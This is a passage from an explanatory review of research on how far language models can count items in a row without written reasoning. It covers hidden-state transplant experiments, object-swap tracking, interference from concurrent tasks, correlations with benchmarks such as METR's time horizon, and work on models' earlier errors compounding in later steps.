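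They used practice pairs to choose how many items to copy, and from which layer upwards, then kept those settings for new pairs. In gpt-oss-20b, copying the last eight items gave exactly the predicted answer in 10 of 13 cases, and came within one of it in 12. Copying four items or fewer had no effect. Gemma 4 26B needed twelve items and gave the predicted answer in 9 of 20 cases, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 7 of 18.

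Two controls make these results convincing despite the small samples. In a sham edit, the researchers wrote a row's own states back into it, which changed none of gpt-oss-20b's 13 answers. They also copied states from an earlier stretch of the donor row. The model then continued from the count at that stretch, not from the donor's total, so the copied states must contain a running count.

However, the count isn't fully separate from position. Gemma succeeded in all nine cases where the transplanted count was no higher than the row's own count, and in none of the other eleven. Padding the rows to bring their positions closer together restored the exact answer in seven of eleven trials.

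### The same transplant on object swaps

Dai and Fan then applied Gemma's settings, unchanged, to a task with nothing to count. The prompt places three to five objects at named locations, describes swaps between locations and asks where an object is. Without written reasoning, Gemma always located a moved object after one swap and did so 88% to 94% of the time after two. After three or four swaps, its accuracy fell to 40% to 75%, although it still reported the last swap perfectly. It was also right at least 83% of the time when the prompt stated the final arrangement. Its main difficulty therefore seems to be updating the arrangement, not reading the text or choosing an answer.

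The researchers paired each two-swap history with a donor history that differed only in the first swap. They then transplanted the donor's hidden states for the line describing the second swap. That line has the same words in both histories, so any effect must come from what the hidden states contain about the first swap.

They had discarded a simpler design, in which the donor text differed from the original in its last swap and they copied the model's states for that line from the donor. This changed the reported location of every affected object, in 144 of 144 answers, but the model also reported the donor's swap as the one it had read. The edit had replaced the content of the text instead of the arrangement of objects that resulted from it.

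The table shows how often the better design produced the location predicted by the donor history. In the last column, the model received all the donor's stored states, which gives a rough ceiling.

| Objects | Donor's first swap | Transplant | Sham edit | All donor states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Different | 56% | 16% | 71% |
| 3 | Left out | 59% | 33% | 78% |
| 4 | Different | 29% | 13% | 65% |
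| 4 | Left out | 47% | 39% | 92% |
| 5 | Different | 28% | 13% | 76% |
| 5 | Left out | 44% | 32% | 91% |

Overall, the transplant produced the predicted location 42% of the time, compared with 22% for the sham edit and 77% for transplanting all the donor's states. The sham rates are high partly because Gemma makes mistakes. If it misses the first swap, for example, it gives the same answer as a donor without that swap. With four objects and the first swap left out, the transplant produced the predicted location in 45 of 96 answers and the sham edit in 37, a difference that could easily be chance.

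The edit was fairly selective. Gemma's output still gave the real first swap every time, and objects that were in the same place in both histories stayed there in 231 of 234 answers. But the edit also disrupted answers to questions that required no tracking. When the prompt stated the correct arrangement, the edit reduced accuracy from 48 of 48 to between 36 and 44.

This is the best evidence for a shared mechanism, but it comes from one model and does not identify the mechanism, as Dai and Fan acknowledge. The states of recent tokens may carry many kinds of conclusions about earlier text. A useful control would transplant a conclusion that involves no updating, such as which of two people is taller. If that transferred equally well, the experiment would provide little evidence about sequential tasks in particular.

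Reasoning in writing before answering undid the transplant's effect. Dai and Fan tested this on 40 histories in which the transplant had changed Gemma's answer. Gemma restated the starting arrangement, applied both swaps and gave the right location in 38 of the 39 complete replies. With three objects, its reasoning averaged 203 tokens, compared with 135 without the transplant. The swaps remain in the prompt, so Gemma can reconstruct the arrangement from them.

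Dai and Fan expect reasoning to be less able to repair a transplanted count, because a row of identical items has no landmarks. They infer this from other counting experiments. Repeating the count transplant with reasoning switched on would test it directly.

### Counting while doing something else

If two tasks draw on the same limited resource, doing both at once should make at least one of them worse. In the first version of their study, Dai and Fan asked GPT-5.4 mini to count a row of markers while answering a reasoning, coding, mathematics or general knowledge question. Reasoning and coding questions increased its counting errors more than irrelevant code of the same length did. Dai and Fan concluded that problem-solving and counting "compete for the exact same limited internal resource".

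That conclusion was too strong. If the model were short of states for counting, a second row to count should have interfered more than the reasoning and coding questions did, but it interfered less. Hard questions could interfere for many other reasons, such as by making the model less likely to follow the counting instruction.

The latest version uses two other models and better controls. One control adds a grid with its answer already printed in the prompt, and the other adds a passage with an easy reading question. The demanding tasks are following a chain of links between words and applying a rule to a row or grid of digits. Dai and Fan scanned each combination five times. These are the average counting limits as a fraction of the limit when the model only counts:

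| Additional task | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with the answer printed | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Reading question | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Chain of links | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Rule applied to a row | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Rule applied to a grid | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Only the chain of links in Claude Sonnet 5 has a clear effect. Gemini's lower result with the grid differs from counting alone at p = 0.03, but with three demanding tasks and two models, one such result could be due to chance. Gemini's grid result also doesn't differ reliably from the control with a printed answer. In single scans, the row rule had seemed to reduce capacity to 0.64 in Gemini and 0.72 in Claude, but neither result held up when Dai and Fan repeated the test.

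Even Claude's result may not show that counting and the chain share a resource. With the chain, Claude's limit was between 62 and 64 in all five scans, but it was also 63 in one scan with the reading question and 64 in one scan of the plain row. The chain may trigger a failure that Claude is already prone to at that length. Varying the chain's length would help distinguish these explanations, because if the two tasks share a resource, the counting limit should fall as the chain grows.

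Tests on three open models didn't settle the question. The models solved the row and grid tasks at most 7% of the time, so these tasks may have put little load on them. In Qwen3.6 35B, the controls alone cut counting capacity roughly in half, so extra text can matter a lot even when it requires almost no work.

### Copying separates the models differently

When a model copies a row into a tool call, it also fails after a few hundred items, sometimes by dropping whole blocks. Copying doesn't require computing a total, so the cause of these errors can't be limited to arithmetic or to choosing a number token.

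But the limits for the two tasks don't rise together. Of the two models that Dai and Fan tested, one counted four times as far as the other but copied slightly fewer items exactly. If one internal limit controlled both tasks, the better counter would probably copy further too. However, the test can't separate errors in reading the row from errors in tracking position or deciding when to stop.

### Do models that count further also track more swaps?

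Dai and Fan fixed their predictions before running a larger test of object tracking. Models followed four objects through a growing number of swaps and answered without written reasoning. Across 22 models, the rank correlation between tracking capacity and counting capacity was 0.66, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.90. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, and 1 means they are identical. The number of swaps the typical model could track was about a tenth of the number of items it could count.

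Most of this relationship comes from differences between companies. Anthropic's models do well on both tasks, and without them the correlation falls to 0.31. After subtracting each company's average, it is 0.24. The individual results show why:

| Model, without reasoning | Items counted | Swaps tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 580 | 131 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 364 | 46 |
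| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 30 | 48 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 10 | 34 |

GPT-5.4 counts eight times as far as GPT-4 Turbo but tracks no more swaps. Two of the DeepSeek models can track more swaps than they can count items. Anthropic's training might improve both abilities separately, which would produce the overall correlation without a shared mechanism.

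Some low scores may have causes other than losing track of the object's location. Qwen3.6 35B gave the object's starting location in 9 of 15 answers and never applied a swap. Gemma 4 26B didn't reliably track the object when Dai and Fan used it through an online service, but the version they ran locally handled one swap perfectly. They couldn't explain the difference.

Another set of tests uses rows and grids of digits. In one task, every run of a chosen digit grows by one cell at each end, and the model must say how many cells will then contain that digit, without seeing the new row. Across 29 models and six such tasks, Dai and Fan found a definite limit in 139 of 174 measurements. These limits correlated at 0.56 with predictions based on counting capacity. The median limit was 0.91 times its prediction, but the medians for individual models ranged from 0.06 to 3.1.

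These tasks are weak evidence that counting predicts other abilities, because every answer is a count. The models' rankings on one digit task also matched their rankings on the other digit tasks (0.77 on average) more closely than their rankings on counting identical items. That suggests the digit tasks share a skill that plain counting measures only partly. Familiarity with the format may also matter. Several models failed with as few as four objects, though their answers were often close.

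### Counting and the length of software tasks

Dai and Fan also compared counting capacity with scores on 66 public benchmarks. The most interesting relationship is with the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. Across 24 models, the rank correlation between time horizon and counting capacity is 0.83.

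Newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so much of this correlation could reflect general ability. A *partial correlation* estimates what remains after allowing for a third quantity. Let c stand for counting capacity, h for the time horizon and g for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Ranking the models by the figures that Dai and Fan list gives

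$$r_{ch\cdot g}=\frac{r_{ch}-r_{cg}r_{hg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{cg}^2)(1-r_{hg}^2)}}=\frac{0.83-0.655\times0.904}{\sqrt{(1-0.655^2)(1-0.904^2)}}\approx0.74$$

Among models with similar general scores, those that count further therefore tend to handle longer software tasks. Two other benchmarks, Balrog and WeirdML, had similarly high raw correlations, but their partial correlations were only 0.07 and 0.30.

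Searching through 66 benchmarks is likely to turn up some strong correlation by chance. Dai and Fan corrected for this by multiplying the p-value by the number of benchmarks, and it stayed below 0.004. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but other causes could still affect both scores. Model size could be one, and Dai and Fan couldn't control for it because most of these models are closed and their sizes are unknown. Companies that train models heavily on long coding tasks might also happen to produce models that count well.

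In a more demanding test, on companies left out of the fit, adding counting capacity raised the explained share of variation in time horizon from 81% to 90%, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −24 to +30 percentage points. From Claude Opus 4 to 4.6, the time horizon rose from 100 to 719 minutes while counting capacity stayed around 600, so something else must explain that improvement. Object tracking seems closer to software work than counting a's does, but its correlation with the time horizon was only 0.44 across 14 models without reasoning.

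The study's first version also reported a nearly linear relationship between the logarithm of counting capacity and scores on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles, among models released after the benchmark. The latest version, which includes more models, finds no overall association. Recent Claude Opus releases got better at the puzzles while their counting capacity fell sharply.

### When a model's own mistakes cause more mistakes

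Long tasks can also fail because the model's earlier mistakes become part of its input once it has written several steps, which can't happen with a single counting question. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated this effect from the difficulty of long inputs.

Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with assigned integers, then one word per turn, and asked for a running sum. The prompt supplied both the values and the method. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but in more than half of the trials it made at least one mistake within 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

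More errors in the history led to more errors at turn 100. Carrying a wrong total forward doesn't alone explain this, because Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. They call the effect *self-conditioning*. Larger models handled long error-free histories almost perfectly, but still became less accurate as errors accumulated.

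Self-conditioning can't explain why a model miscounts a row when it answers immediately. Dai and Fan ask about each length in a separate prompt, so the model hasn't seen any of its earlier answers. A model could therefore have a small counting capacity and no problem with self-conditioning, or a large capacity and a problem with self-conditioning.

Qwen3's thinking mode removed the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models didn't refer back to those answers in their reasoning, which may be why the errors no longer mattered. Deleting the history also helped models that weren't using a thinking mode.

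Thinking doesn't protect models from every kind of earlier error, though. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models an incorrect draft solution to a problem and told them to check it before solving the problem themselves. Accuracy typically fell by 10% to 20%. On a set of competition problems from 2024, gpt-oss-20b dropped from 52% to 18%, but GPT-5 only from 89% to 88%. Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't fix this. In an arithmetic puzzle, their new attempts were still structured like the bad draft. A model told to check a draft of the same problem can't easily ignore it, as it could a sum from a previous turn.

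Models can also fail this way on questions they normally answer reliably. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on the same questions with and without earlier wrong answers in the conversation. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the two was 0.30 after two wrong answers and about zero after ten, so by then its normal accuracy on a question barely predicted whether it would get that question right.

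Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, found an internal mechanism by which one answer can influence the next. In 22 open models, answering yes or no to "Is chess a sport?" shifted the answer to a related question about chess. Removing one direction from the hidden states eliminated at least 83% of the effect. Because the study tested judgements rather than calculation errors, the same direction may not cause self-conditioning in arithmetic. But the result shows that an earlier answer can bias a later one even when the model has not run out of capacity.

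Errors also cluster when AI agents do real work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents wrote software, used computers or analysed scientific data. In the runs where every step was labelled, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Agents recovered from their first mistake in only 30.5% of runs. These figures can't show how much earlier errors contribute to the clustering, because a difficult stretch of work would also produce several errors in a row.

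A later step may also be wrong because an earlier step gave it bad data. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) gives the example of a missing filter in an early query that distorts all the analysis built on it. An agent could carry out every later step perfectly and still reach the wrong result. This can happen without self-conditioning or a limit on internal state.

For some tasks, a simple remedy is to show the model only the current state at each step, so it can't see its earlier mistakes. *LEAD* (2026) tests this method on puzzles. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies it on a much larger scale to the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves disks between three pegs. It assigns each move to a separate agent and uses voting to catch errors. Together, the agents solved a version with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The length of a sequence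 alone evidently doesn't cause failure when each step can start from a complete written state.

### The case for a limit on task modeling

Dai and Fan propose that counting capacity measures a broader ability they call *task modeling*, which involves keeping track of a task's state internally while applying its rule. A model can score higher on a benchmark because the format is familiar, without improving at task modeling. It may also need less task modeling if it writes the state down.

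The idea explains several results that otherwise look unrelated. Gemma can still read the swaps after it loses track of the objects, much as models can still read a long row that they can't count. The same transplant affected both tasks with no new tuning. Reasoning greatly extended object tracking, where the text names each location, but it didn't do the same for the median model's counting. The relationship with METR's time horizon also remains after adjusting for general ability, as one would expect if long software jobs sometimes depend on state that the model hasn't written down.

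Some other comparisons are hard to reconcile with a shared limit. OpenAI's models without reasoning track only four to seven swaps, although their counting capacities range from 25 to 210. Sinha and colleagues found that, in a single turn with reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, yet Dai and Fan measured counting capacities of 101 for GPT-5 and 120 for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison doesn't refute the hypothesis, because GPT-5 could have written down its partial sums, but it shows that counting capacity may predict little once a model can write down intermediate results.

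To be testable, the hypothesis must also specify which results would contradict it. Otherwise, its defenders could explain away success on a long task by saying that the model must have written the state down, and failure on a short one by blaming an unfamiliar format. A fair test would use a format the model already handles well and require an immediate answer, with the expected result specified in advance.

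In one such test, researchers could train one model to count much longer rows and a second model to do a task that doesn't require counting on rows of the same length, then measure how many swaps each can track. If the first model's counting capacity rose from 50 to 500 but its tracking didn't improve, the same limit would be unlikely to explain both failures. If its tracking did improve, that would support the hypothesis only if the second model's tracking didn't.

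Ablation could also test the hypothesis. Researchers could find the components in gpt-oss-20b that carry the running count from one item to the next and switch them off. If the model could no longer count but tracked objects as well as before, the hypothesis would be wrong for that model, even if the two abilities correlate strongly across other models.
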